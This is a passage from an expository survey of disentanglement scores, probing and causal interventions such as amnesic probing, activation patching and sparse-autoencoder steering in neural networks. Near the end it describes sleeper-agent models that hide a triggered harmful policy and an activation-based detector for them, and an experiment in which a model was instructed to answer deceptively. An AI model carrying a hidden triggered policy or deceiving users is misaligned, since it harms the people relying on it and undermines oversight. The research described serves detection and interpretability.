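Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity is undefined for code C, (s, s XOR t). The first entry is the shape and scores 1, but the second entry alone carries no information about either factor. Its largest mutual information θ is therefore 0, and the formula divides zero by zero. InfoM has the same problem, because the second entry varies and so stays in the calculation.

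*GDLAM* (2026), a paper on pretraining models for robots and other embodied systems, still uses Ridgeway and Mozer's score and adds a small constant to keep the calculation stable. If such a constant goes in the denominator, the second entry of code C gets a perfect score of 1 because the numerator is still zero. Real data raise a similar problem because estimates from a finite sample are rarely exactly zero. An entry of pure noise might appear to carry 0.002 bits about one factor and 0.001 about another, and it would then score 0.75. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of these scores, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) attribute the measure's over-optimistic results to this division by the largest value.

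*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) proposes a score that subtracts instead of dividing. For each entry and each factor, it uses the share of the whole code's information about the factor that the entry carries by itself. An entry's modularity is its largest share minus the root mean square of its other shares. The second entry of code C scores 0 − 0 = 0, and the whole code scores 0.5.

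The D score is also defined, because the probe sees both entries together. Predicting shape requires only the first entry, while predicting colour requires both equally. The first entry therefore has an importance of 1 for shape and ½ for colour, which gives it a D of 0.08. The second matters only for colour, so its D is 1. The average D, weighted by importance, is 0.31. C is 0.5, because shape requires one entry and colour requires two.

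| Code | Ridgeway and Mozer | InfoM | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (s, t) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: (s + t, s − t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: (s, s XOR t) | undefined | undefined | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| D: noisy (s, t) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Flipping the second entry of code C changes the object's colour but not its shape, so the entry can be used to control colour even though reading it reveals nothing about the colour. Flipping the first entry changes both shape and colour. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) define two terms for this behaviour in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*. An entry is *consistent* with a factor if the factor never changes while the entry stays fixed, and *restricted* to a factor if changing the entry alone changes no other factor. In code C, the first entry is consistent with shape but not restricted to it, and the second is restricted to colour but not consistent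 with it.

Shu and colleagues require both consistency and restrictedness for disentanglement, and note that mutual-information scores do not measure restrictedness. They found trained networks that had only one of these properties for object colour in Shapes3D. Inspecting a factor requires consistency, while changing it without side effects requires restrictedness.

### Separation and decodability in trained encoders

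Ridgeway and Mozer trained β-VAEs on the video-game characters, which vary in seven factors such as hair, armour and weapon. As β, the strength of the separation penalty, increased, the codes became more modular but less explicit, as measured by mean AUC. This is probably because the penalty also reduces how much information the code carries about the image, so some detail is lost.

This trade-off seems to come from the β-VAE rather than from modularity itself. Ridgeway and Mozer's own method beat every β-VAE on both scores, although its training data also indicated which images matched on a factor or showed the same character, while the β-VAEs learned from images alone. Hsu and colleagues trained all their encoders without such information and still found little sign of a trade-off. The table shows their averages over four datasets.

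| Encoder | InfoM | InfoE | InfoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Quantized autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The β-VAE's codes are more modular than the ordinary autoencoder's and just as explicit. However, Hsu and colleagues kept only autoencoders that reconstructed their images almost perfectly, which would have excluded β-VAEs whose penalty made them lose much information. Factors can also be linearly decodable without being well separated. On Shapes3D, the ordinary autoencoder has an InfoE of 0.98 but an InfoM of only 0.41.

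In Eastwood and colleagues' comparison on MPI3D-Real, with neural networks as probes, D is 0.15 for the VAE and 0.46 for the β-VAE. E barely differs, at 0.71 and 0.74, while informativeness falls slightly, from 0.99 to 0.96. The pattern on Cars3D is similar but weaker, with D rising from 0.18 to 0.27, E falling from 0.80 to 0.78, and informativeness falling from 0.95 to 0.94. Mean AUC falls when a code loses information, but E need not, so the drop in explicitness that Ridgeway and Mozer reported could have been mostly a loss of information.

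The next table gives the D and C scores on MPI3D-Real for the six codes whose I and E scores appeared earlier.

| Code | D, networks | C, networks | D, forests | C, forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy true values | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Linearly mixed true values | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Pre-trained ResNet18 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
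| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

The linearly mixed values behave almost like code B. Their D and C are 0 in theory and low when measured, even though their I and E are both 1.0 with networks. The VAE separates the factors no better than this deliberate mixture.

With forests as probes, the raw pixels have a D of 0.84, more than twice that of the β-VAE, which was designed to separate factors. This is surprising, because a pixel's value in these photographs depends on several factors at once. D is probably high because a forest can choose from 12,288 pixels and use one group for the background colour and another for the camera height. D measures only which entries the probe uses for each factor, not everything an entry could reveal. With networks as probes, the same pixels have a D of only 0.22. A high D is therefore weak evidence of separation when the code is very long.

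A code can also be modular while carrying almost no information about the factors. Carbonneau and colleagues built artificial codes with one entry for each of eight factors and replaced more and more of each entry with noise. They conclude that modularity is meaningful only if the code contains some information about the factors, but that a code can be highly modular and compact with minimal explicitness. By explicitness they mean that the code determines the factor, which is closer to informativeness as defined here. If the entries of Code D flipped with a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.1, each would carry about 0.0003 bits about its factor, but the code's modularity would still be 1. Even when the entries were pure noise, Carbonneau and colleagues found D and C scores above 0.3 with the lasso, because it happened to give some entries more weight than others.

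### What perfect scores imply

*Identifiability* is a guarantee that a code equals the true factors up to a stated kind of transformation. Researchers usually prove it for a learning method, and they need assumptions to do so. As Hsu and colleagues explain, many different sets of independent variables can generate the same data, so the data alone do not show which is the true one. Eastwood and colleagues ask the narrower question of what perfect scores imply about a particular code.

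| Scores equal to 1 | What the code must be |
|---|---|
| D, C, I and E | The factors themselves, in any order and with signs possibly reversed |
| D, C and I | An invertible function of one factor in each entry, in any order |
| I and E | An invertible linear transformation of the factors |

The argument for the first two rows starts from the table of importances. If D is 1, each entry matters for only one factor, and if C is 1, each factor depends on only one entry. When there are as many entries as factors, this pairs them one to one. If I is also 1, the probe predicts every factor perfectly, so each factor is a function of its partner entry alone. With a linear probe, that function multiplies the entry by a constant. Since Eastwood and colleagues scale all factors and entries to a variance of 1, the constant must be 1 or −1.

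D and C give the one-to-one pairing only if the code has exactly as many entries as there are factors. For a linear probe, the importances must also be the relative sizes of its weights. A nonlinear probe must be invertible and differentiable, and an entry's importance must be zero exactly when the prediction doesn't depend on that entry. The results that use E also require the weakest probe in the series to be linear.

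Code A satisfies the first row and code B the third, again with networks whose weakest member is linear. A code that stored the cube of each factor would satisfy the second row but not the first, because linear regression cannot undo cubing. Code C satisfies none of the rows because, although its informativeness is perfect, it mixes the factors in a way that no linear step can reverse.

These distinctions are the main advantage of reporting four scores. A common alternative is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average correlation between each factor and the code entry most correlated with it. Code B has no noise and mixes the factors completely, as its D of 0 and its I and E of 1 show. Its MCC of about 0.71 would instead suggest a fairly good but noisy code.

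In practice the conditions rarely hold in full. Measured scores fall short of 1, and the theorems do not cover imperfect scores such as a D of 0.97. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE can give zero importance to an entry that the probe uses, if the entry helps on some examples and hurts on others. Random-forest importances do not have this flaw, but forests are not invertible.

The length condition is a particular problem for language models. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders had high D, I and E scores but a low C. Most entries responded to one property of a sentence, such as its tense, but a probe generally needed about 10 entries before its accuracy levelled off. They infer that the autoencoders identify the four properties they tested up to a linear transformation. But an invertible linear transformation requires as many entries as factors, and these codes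 have far more than four, so it is safer to conclude that a linear probe can recover each property. When they later changed single entries, they found that high scores don't guarantee control over one property at a time.

### When each factor has its own decoder

Before dropping the unneeded parts of a code, a designer has to know whether the remaining parts are sufficient. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, prove when they are. They assume that every combination of factor values is possible, that different combinations produce different observations, and that the code consists of one known part for each factor, where a part may have several entries.

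Zhang and Sugiyama call an encoder modular if each part i of the code depends only on factor i. They call it explicit if some function, however complicated, recovers all the factors from the code. They prove that every modular and explicit encoder has a *modular decoder*, which recovers each factor from its own part of the code alone.

Because the encoder is explicit, two objects that differ only in colour must have different codes. These codes can differ only in the part for colour, because the encoder is also modular. Different colours therefore always give different values of that part, so the part determines the colour. A task that depends only on colour can then be solved from that part alone.

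Neither condition is enough by itself. An encoder that gives every image the same code is modular, because no part depends on the wrong factor, but the code carries no information. Code B is explicit in this sense, but neither entry determines shape or colour. The converse of the theorem is also false. An encoder could store all the factors in every part. Each factor would then have its own decoder, but changing one factor would change every part.

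Code C satisfies Ridgeway and Mozer's verbal definition of modularity, that each entry conveys information about at most one factor, because its second entry conveys information about neither factor. But colour has no decoder of its own, so by the theorem the code cannot be modular in Zhang and Sugiyama's sense. Its second entry changes whenever either factor does. Zhang and Sugiyama's definition concerns what an entry depends on, and is better for a designer who wants to drop entries.

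Modular and explicit codes can still cause problems for editing. If the part for shape holds two copies of the shape, changing only one copy produces a code that no object has. For people who want to move freely through the space of codes, Zhang and Sugiyama therefore add the requirement that every possible code correspond to some combination of factors.

### The dispute over what disentanglement includes

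*Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) reports common agreement that a disentangled code should be modular, compact and explicit. However, among researchers who work on the definition, only modularity has close to general support.

Eastwood and Williams included compactness in the original DCI framework, but Ridgeway and Mozer reject it as a requirement. They give the example of an object's orientation, which can be encoded as the pair (sin θ, cos θ). This is less compact than the single number θ, but it keeps 359 degrees close to 1 degree. They also argue that requiring the shortest possible code makes a network harder to train, since redundancy allows many equally good solutions.

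Carbonneau and colleagues tested the scores on such a code, storing four angles as eight entries, a sine and a cosine for each. With random forests, modularity was 1.0 but compactness only 0.7. That compactness is close to the formula's value of 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67 for importance split evenly over two of eight entries. They too consider modularity more important, because many useful factors are composites. A speaker's identity, for example, involves pitch, speech rate and other qualities that even experts cannot fully list, so a network can't be expected to store it in a single number.

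A code with more active entries than there are factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, as Hsu and colleagues point out. If each entry concerns only one factor, at least one factor must have more than one entry. This is another reason to choose between the two properties. Hsu and colleagues put modularity first, explicitness second and compactness a distant third.

Definitions of disentanglement also differ on linear decoding. Ridgeway and Mozer require it, but Higgins and colleagues do not. They base their definition on transformations instead of factors. In their example, an object on a grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour, and each transformation leaves the other two properties unchanged. A code is disentangled if it divides into parts such that each kind of transformation affects only one part. A part can have any number of dimensions.

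This definition excludes some factors that seem separable, such as an object's rotations about the x, y and z axes. A quarter turn about x followed by one about y leaves the object in a different orientation from the same turns in the opposite order. Because the order matters, Higgins and colleagues conclude that the three rotations have to share one part of the code.

Their definition also allows any choice of axes. Changing the shape of an object moves code B along the direction (1, 1), and changing the colour moves it along (1, −1). Each factor has its own direction, so code B appears to qualify as disentangled, although its D is 0. Carbonneau and colleagues likewise object that rotating a perfect code lowers its scores even though the factors stay independent, and they would prefer a measure that recognised this independence.

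When a code has as many entries as factors and a linear decoder recovers them all, some change of axes always turns the code into the factors themselves. A definition of modularity that accepts every change of axes would therefore add nothing to linear decodability for such codes. Scores tied to individual entries also measure whether a person can find the factors without labels.

Shu and colleagues propose splitting explicitness into two properties: whether the code determines the factor, and whether the relation between them is simple. They leave simplicity out of their own definition, and Zhang and Sugiyama in effect do the same by allowing any decoder. The split would remove some of the disagreement, since nearly everyone wants the information to be present and the dispute is mostly about whether it must also be easy to decode.

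The choice of definition affects which network a developer selects. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs, with six values of β and six code lengths, on both Cars3D and a set of toy photographs, and ranked them by each of the scores in their review. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were close to opposite. Developers could therefore choose different networks as the most disentangled even if they used scores designed to measure the same property.

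## Use: whether the network acts on what can be decoded

A researcher can compute all the scores discussed so far without knowing what the rest of the network does with the code. This is fine for an engineer who plans to detach the encoder and build something else on it, but not for someone who wants to explain why the network gave a particular answer. A decodable factor that had no effect on the answer cannot be part of the explanation.

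Some philosophers and neuroscientists hold that a system represents a factor only if its behaviour depends on the internal state that carries the factor. One argument is that decodability alone excludes very little, since even an untrained transformer's codes determine every grammatical fact about a text. Allowing only linear probes excludes many of these cases, but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a code can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access, and a linear probe may well find it.

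Errors give another reason to ask whether a network uses what a probe can decode. When a robot closes its hand on an object that isn't there, Baker and colleagues suggest looking for an internal state that had the effect a real object would have had. A probe might decode "object present" from several of the robot's states at that moment, but only a state that drives the hand can explain the mistake, and correcting any of the others would not fix it.

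### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers talk about representation. The fusiform face area, a region of the visual cortex, illustrates all three. Suppose it responds to electrical sockets that look like faces exactly as it does to real faces.

At level 1, representations as information, a state represents anything it carries information about. A person's heart rate represents their anxiety, and the face area represents "a face or something like a face", so its response to a face-like socket is not a mistake. At level 2, representations as usable, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. If the goal is to recognise people, the face area misrepresents the socket as a face. Level 3, representations as used, requires evidence that the state affects what the system does. Such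 evidence exists for the face area, because electrically stimulating it makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

Baker and colleagues do not consider level 3 the best of the three. At level 1, computer scientists can study properties such as disentanglement without first agreeing on what counts as a representation. Level 2 helps explain how a system could perform a task, and level 3 helps explain how it actually does. Evidence of use also doesn't settle what the state is about, a question the other levels address more directly. Biologists have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and triggers the capture of prey, but they still disagree about whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving objects".

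Level 3 evidence is hard to obtain from brains, where stimulation or damage usually affects a whole region. This may be why, in an informal poll that Baker and colleagues held at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some researchers placed their own thinking at a higher level than their publications, and none placed it lower. But in an artificial network, a researcher can change any number. In an *intervention*, the researcher changes some of the network's activations (the numbers its units put out) and observes how the network's output changes.

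### Removing a property

If a network uses a factor, removing that factor from its code should make the network worse at its task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a test and applied it to BERT. They removed a grammatical property from BERT's last-layer code for a word, then passed the result to the part of BERT that predicts the word.

To remove a property, they first train a linear probe for it. The probe's weights form a vector w, which points in the direction along which the code says most about the property, at least as far as the probe can tell. They then subtract the part of the code h that lies along that direction:

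h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

For code B, (s + t, s − t), the probe for colour has the weights (1, −1), up to scale, so h · w is 2t and ‖w‖² is 2. The formula subtracts t × (1, −1) and leaves (s, s), which still encodes shape but not colour. For code C, however, no linear probe can decode colour, so the method has nothing to remove, even if the network uses colour.

Removing one direction from a real code is rarely enough to stop probes from decoding the factor. Elazar and colleagues therefore train a second probe on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common value. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

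Performance could drop simply because the code has lost too many dimensions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word. The words were visible to BERT in this test, so its accuracy before any removal was 94 per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
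|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, while always guessing the more common answer gives 59 per cent. Yet BERT predicts words just as well without this information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer use them in the last one. Across the six properties, they found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property hurt word prediction. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the two rows about phrases show that a property can be easy to decode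 and still make no difference to the output.

The row for dependency labels is weaker evidence of use than it looks. Removing the labels lowered BERT's accuracy by 87 percentage points, but removing random directions lowered it by 82. INLP had removed 738 directions from codes with only 768 entries, so little information of any kind can have survived. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, as its training does, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.7 per cent. In another control, they gave BERT the true dependency labels back and retrained the final step, but accuracy recovered only to 74 per cent, so the procedure must have removed more than the labels.

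### Gentler ways to remove information

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests with methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection subtracts the average code of all other words from the average code of the words with a given label, then removes the resulting direction. It removes one direction per label, so 41 for dependency labels, compared with 779 for INLP in the rerun. LEACE removes a similar number and is proven to leave no linear information about the property. Both methods reduced a probe's accuracy on dependency labels from about 76 per cent to 14 per cent, close to the 11 per cent achieved by guessing.

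| Word accuracy after removal | Dependency label | Part of speech, fine-grained | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

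In the rerun, INLP lowered accuracy less than its random-removal control did for two of the three properties, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. The gentler methods do give such evidence, because random removal on the same scale had almost no effect. With these methods, removing dependency labels lowers BERT's accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, rather than 87, and fine-grained parts of speech now matter more than dependency labels. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the true labels after a gentle removal, accuracy rose above 96 per cent for every property, which suggests that the removal had taken out little else that BERT needed.

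The damage was also very uneven across parts of speech, which a single average per property hides. After either gentle method removed the coarse parts of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 percentage points from 88 per cent, while accuracy on verbs did not fall.

Better methods reduce collateral damage but may not eliminate it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared several techniques and found that stronger interventions generally controlled the target property more completely but left other properties less intact. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes the same point about nonlinear interventions, which could remove the colour from code C but have more freedom to disturb everything else.

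### When removal changes nothing

Behaviour that stays the same after a removal is also hard to interpret. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, performance can survive the removal of something the network normally uses, because the network may hold the same information in several places or reach the same answer by another route. The researcher may also have removed the wrong direction.

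In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks trained on both images and text use visual information when they reason about text alone. They found the direction of the difference between a network's average activations for text and for images, then removed it while the network worked on written problems. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on following directions around a grid but rose by 5.6 points on Boolean logic.

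BAGEL, another of the networks, has one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them. Removing the direction for the generation pathway hurt performance on spatial problems by 16.8 points more than on logic problems. The direction for the understanding pathway was also informative, since a probe given nothing else reached 73 per cent accuracy. But removing it did not hurt performance on spatial problems more than on logic problems.

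When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions from BAGEL's understanding pathway instead of one, accuracy fell by 20 points on spatial problems and by 32 on logic. The network evidently depends on something in those directions, so it may use the spatial information encoded in that pathway. But that information is so mixed up with other things that nobody has managed to remove it by itself.

In a larger version of Chameleon, the effect of removing a direction depended on how the direction was estimated. Zhang and colleagues first estimated it from the network's table of input vectors and from artificial sequences. Removing it had no effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths, which on its own would have suggested that the network does not use the information. They then estimated the direction again from real images that had passed through the network's own image processing.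 Removing this direction lowered performance on spatial problems by 33 points more than on logic problems.

### Swapping activations between runs

Another test, activation patching, replaces activations instead of deleting them. The researcher runs a network on two inputs that differ in one factor and copies some activations from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the answer for the first input, the copied activations carry something that the network acts on. Its advantage over deletion is that the copied values come from a real run, so the later layers receive the kind of values they normally handle, though perhaps in an unusual combination.

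In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared activation patching with linear probes in a vision transformer that counts objects. The network cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each patch at each of its 12 layers. The tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. An extra token, the CLS token, belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. The network computes its answer from the CLS token at the last layer.

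Huang and Chang trained the network on images of one to ten black shapes, either squares that fill one patch or rectangles that fill three, until it made no mistakes. They then took an image with two objects, A and B, and made a copy without B. The network answered 2 for the first image and 1 for the second. They copied tokens between the two runs, one layer at a time, and recorded when the answer changed.

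Copying the token for object B into the image without B amounts to adding an object and, as expected, changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. Object A is present in both images, so it was more surprising that copying its token from the two-object run into the one-object run also changed the answer from 1 to 2, this time in the middle layers. Copying it in the opposite direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. By the middle layers, A's token must have contained some information about the rest of the image. Copying the CLS token changed the answer only in the final layers.

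The probes gave a very different picture of where the count is.

| Layers | Object tokens: linear probe | Object tokens: does copying change the answer? | CLS token: linear probe | CLS token: does copying change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low accuracy | Yes, for the object in one image only | Low accuracy | No |
| Middle | Weak but improving | Yes, for the object in both images | Above 90% | No |
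| Final | Above 90% | No | Above 90% | Yes |

In the copying experiment, the CLS token had little influence on the network's answer in the middle layers, and the object tokens had none in the last layers, even though probes could decode the count from both. Huang and Chang propose that attention is still moving information about the count from the object tokens to the CLS token in the middle layers, so what the CLS token already contains has little effect on the answer. They suggest that this transfer is over by the last layers, so the object tokens no longer matter. They call this explanation preliminary, but the pattern held in all 20 pairs of images they tried.

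The redundancy objection applies to the result for the CLS token. After the swap, the object tokens still contain information about the original image, and attention can use it to correct the CLS token. The count in the CLS token might therefore contribute to the answer normally but be overridden by the object tokens when the two disagree.

The opposite mismatch, in which tokens change the answer even though the count is hard to decode from them, may be partly a limitation of the probes. Huang and Chang trained each probe on about 750 of their 1,000 images, while each token's vector has 768 entries. With more data or capacity, probes might have found the count in the object tokens much earlier. A probe for the count also needs the exact number, whereas changing an answer from 1 to 2 requires only some sign of another object. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, Huang and Chang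 copied the rectangle's token from a three-object image into an image with only the rectangle. The answer rose from 1 to 2 in two of the middle layers but never reached 3. The token seems to carry a rough indication that there are more objects, which the network uses but a probe for exact counts would largely miss.

Huang and Chang recommend using both methods because copying alone shows that a token matters, but not what it contributes. This limit remains even though every activation in the network can be inspected.

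### Steering one feature at a time

To control a network, a designer must know that it uses a factor and also be able to change that factor without changing the others. High modularity scores suggest that this should be possible, and Mueller and colleagues tested this prediction.

They worked with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for taking apart the codes of language models. A single entry of such a code often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the code x as a much longer list of numbers f, called features, and then rebuilds the code from them:

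f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt code x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the features. The penalty pushes most features to zero for any input, in the hope that each remaining one will stand for something a person can recognise. The Top-K variant drops the penalty and keeps only the largest features, 128 in this study. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the differences between the codes of two sentences instead of from single codes.

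Mueller and colleagues generated about 380,000 sentences with known factors. The features of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness, so the researchers expected that changing one feature would leave the other factors unchanged but might have too little effect on its own factor.

To steer a factor value such as "positive sentiment", they find the feature most strongly correlated with it. They run the language model on a sentence up to a chosen layer, compute the features, and set that feature to five times its highest value on the training sentences. They then rebuild the code from the altered features, add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and run the remaining layers. Probes at the last layer measure how far the log-odds, a rescaled form of probability, have moved for each of the 11 factor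 values: two voices, two tenses, three sentiments and four subject areas.

The *selectivity* of a feature is the size of the intended change divided by the sum of all changes to the values of other factors. The *independence* of a factor value is the size of the change caused by its own feature divided by the sum of the changes caused by features for other factors. Neither score has an upper limit, and a score of 1 means the intended change is as large as all the unintended changes combined. The table shows averages for training sentences in which the factors were almost uncorrelated.

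| Sparse autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Independence, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B | Independence, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

With a selectivity of 0.29, the unintended changes add up to about three and a half times the intended one. That total covers between seven and nine factor values, so a feature that moved every value equally would score only 0.11 to 0.14. All these features therefore favour their own factor, but none comes close to changing that factor alone. Even the most selective feature in these settings scored 1.01, which means its unintended changes added up to about as much as the intended one. When Mueller and colleagues made science sentences much more likely to be positive in the training data, with a correlation of 0.9, the scores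 did not get consistently worse. Correlated data therefore do not seem to be the main cause of the low selectivity.

Interference between features does not explain the side effects either. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for both language models and all three kinds of autoencoder. Each feature acts independently of the other and affects several factors by itself.

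Code B is similar in that each of its two entries affects both factors, but the effects of changing them add up exactly. If the effects of real features are equally regular, a designer might cancel a side effect by adjusting a second feature, just as the right changes to both entries of code B change colour alone. Mueller and colleagues did not test this.

### How far the steering results reach

Setting a feature to five times its maximum produces a code that never occurs in the language model's ordinary use, so the later layers' response to it may reveal little about how they handle normal text. Mueller and colleagues tried strengths from 0.1 to 5 when they tested whether effects add up, but their selectivity scores come from the strongest setting, so selectivity might be better within the normal range.

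A feature that detects a property of the input does not necessarily control the output, so they repeated the test with features chosen for their influence on the last layer. The effects were much larger but slightly less selective.

Mueller and colleagues intervene causally, but they measure the effects with a probe at the last layer, which they use as a stand-in for what the model would write. Some of the side effects may therefore concern information that can be decoded at the last layer but has little influence on the text. They also show a few examples of steered text, which generally changed in the expected direction, but these are too few to settle the question.

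*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that successful steering is evidence of causal influence but does not explain how a network works, because steering may affect several features or take a route that the network does not normally use. The same caution applies when steering goes wrong. The experiment shows that high D, I and E scores do not ensure that a designer can change one factor without affecting others. It does not show whether the model mixes the factors when it processes ordinary sentences.

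### Taking a working direction apart

A single probe may contain both information that the network uses and information that it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a probe direction that affects behaviour and asked which parts of it are responsible for the effect.

In one experiment, researchers instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. At layer 20, a single direction distinguished the true statements from the false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Removing this direction from the code reversed 18 per cent of the model's answers. Under the standard of amnesic probing, this change counts as evidence that the model uses the direction, although more than 80 per cent of the answers stayed the same.

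Tiwari and colleagues next expressed the code in terms of the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and then by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a tiny change in the feature. The rankings overlapped little, with only 12 features in the top 100 of both, though chance would have produced fewer than one. They then removed small sets of features and counted how many answers changed.

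| What they removed | Answers reversed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's output, taking into account how active they are | 18% |
| 16 features that rank high on both lists | 12% |
| 16 features closest to the probe direction | 6 to 7% |
| 16 features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5% |
| 16 random features | 1% |

Removing the 16 features closest to the probe direction had only about half the effect of removing the 16 that ranked high on both lists, even though it changed the probe's output about three times as much and removed more than twice as much of the code. The probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which features the model acts on. They are still of some use, because Tiwari and colleagues found the most effective small set by using the probe and taking account of how active each feature was.

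These interventions are small, which answers some of the objections to removal and steering. Removing the features that rank high on both lists shortened the code by about 6 per cent on average, and the model still answered every question with "True" or "False". But the gap between the sets may be narrower than the table suggests. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, features high on both lists reversed 12 per cent of the answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for an equal number of features that only matched the probe. The study covers only one model, one layer and one task.

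A feature's causal effect on a model's answers does not reveal what the feature means. In a test on 800 statements, removing the causally active features of the direction that separates true statements from false ones changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true.

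### Uses for information that the network ignores

Even if interventions worked perfectly, information with no effect on a network's behaviour could still be worth finding. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language by its sound alone, which doesn't help them understand or answer anyone. Once the person learns the language, the memory starts to affect what they say. A test of their behaviour before then would have missed the memory. Such a test would also miss information that a network starts to use only after its developers train it for a new task.

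Someone outside the system can also read a code. Engineers could use a person's brain activity as a login signature, whatever that activity does in the brain. A developer who wanted a quick answer from Huang and Chang's counting network could attach a probe to the CLS token in the middle layers and skip the remaining layers. The probe would be over 90 per cent accurate, even though the network itself does not act on the token until later.

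A safety monitor can also detect that something is wrong without identifying the activations that cause the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments with "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden harmful policy. Researchers built a detector from the difference between a model's average activations for contrasting answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector distinguished triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUC above 0.99, even though they built it without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

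However, people who decode a network's activity from outside sometimes need to consider whether the network itself uses what they decode. Baker and colleagues mention research on brain-computer interfaces in monkeys, which decode neural activity to control an external device. The activity patterns that work well for this appear to be largely those already well established in the animal's brain, presumably because the brain already uses them.

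## How much of a decoding score comes from the code

A safety monitor or a brain-computer interface needs decoding that stays accurate in use, whatever makes it accurate. To draw conclusions about the encoder, researchers also have to know why a decoding score is high. The encoder may have made the factor easy to read. But the probe may have done much of the computation itself, an untrained network might have scored just as well, or the test data may have let the probe guess the factor from something else.

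### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test of how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a set of English sentences, out of 45 possibilities, using codes from the first layer of the language model ELMo. For comparison, they created a *control task*, in which each word is given a random part of speech that it keeps in every sentence, so a probe can only memorise the answers. They drew common parts of speech more often than rare ones, but "pizza" might still always be a verb. Voita and Titov later used these random tags to test description length.

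A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
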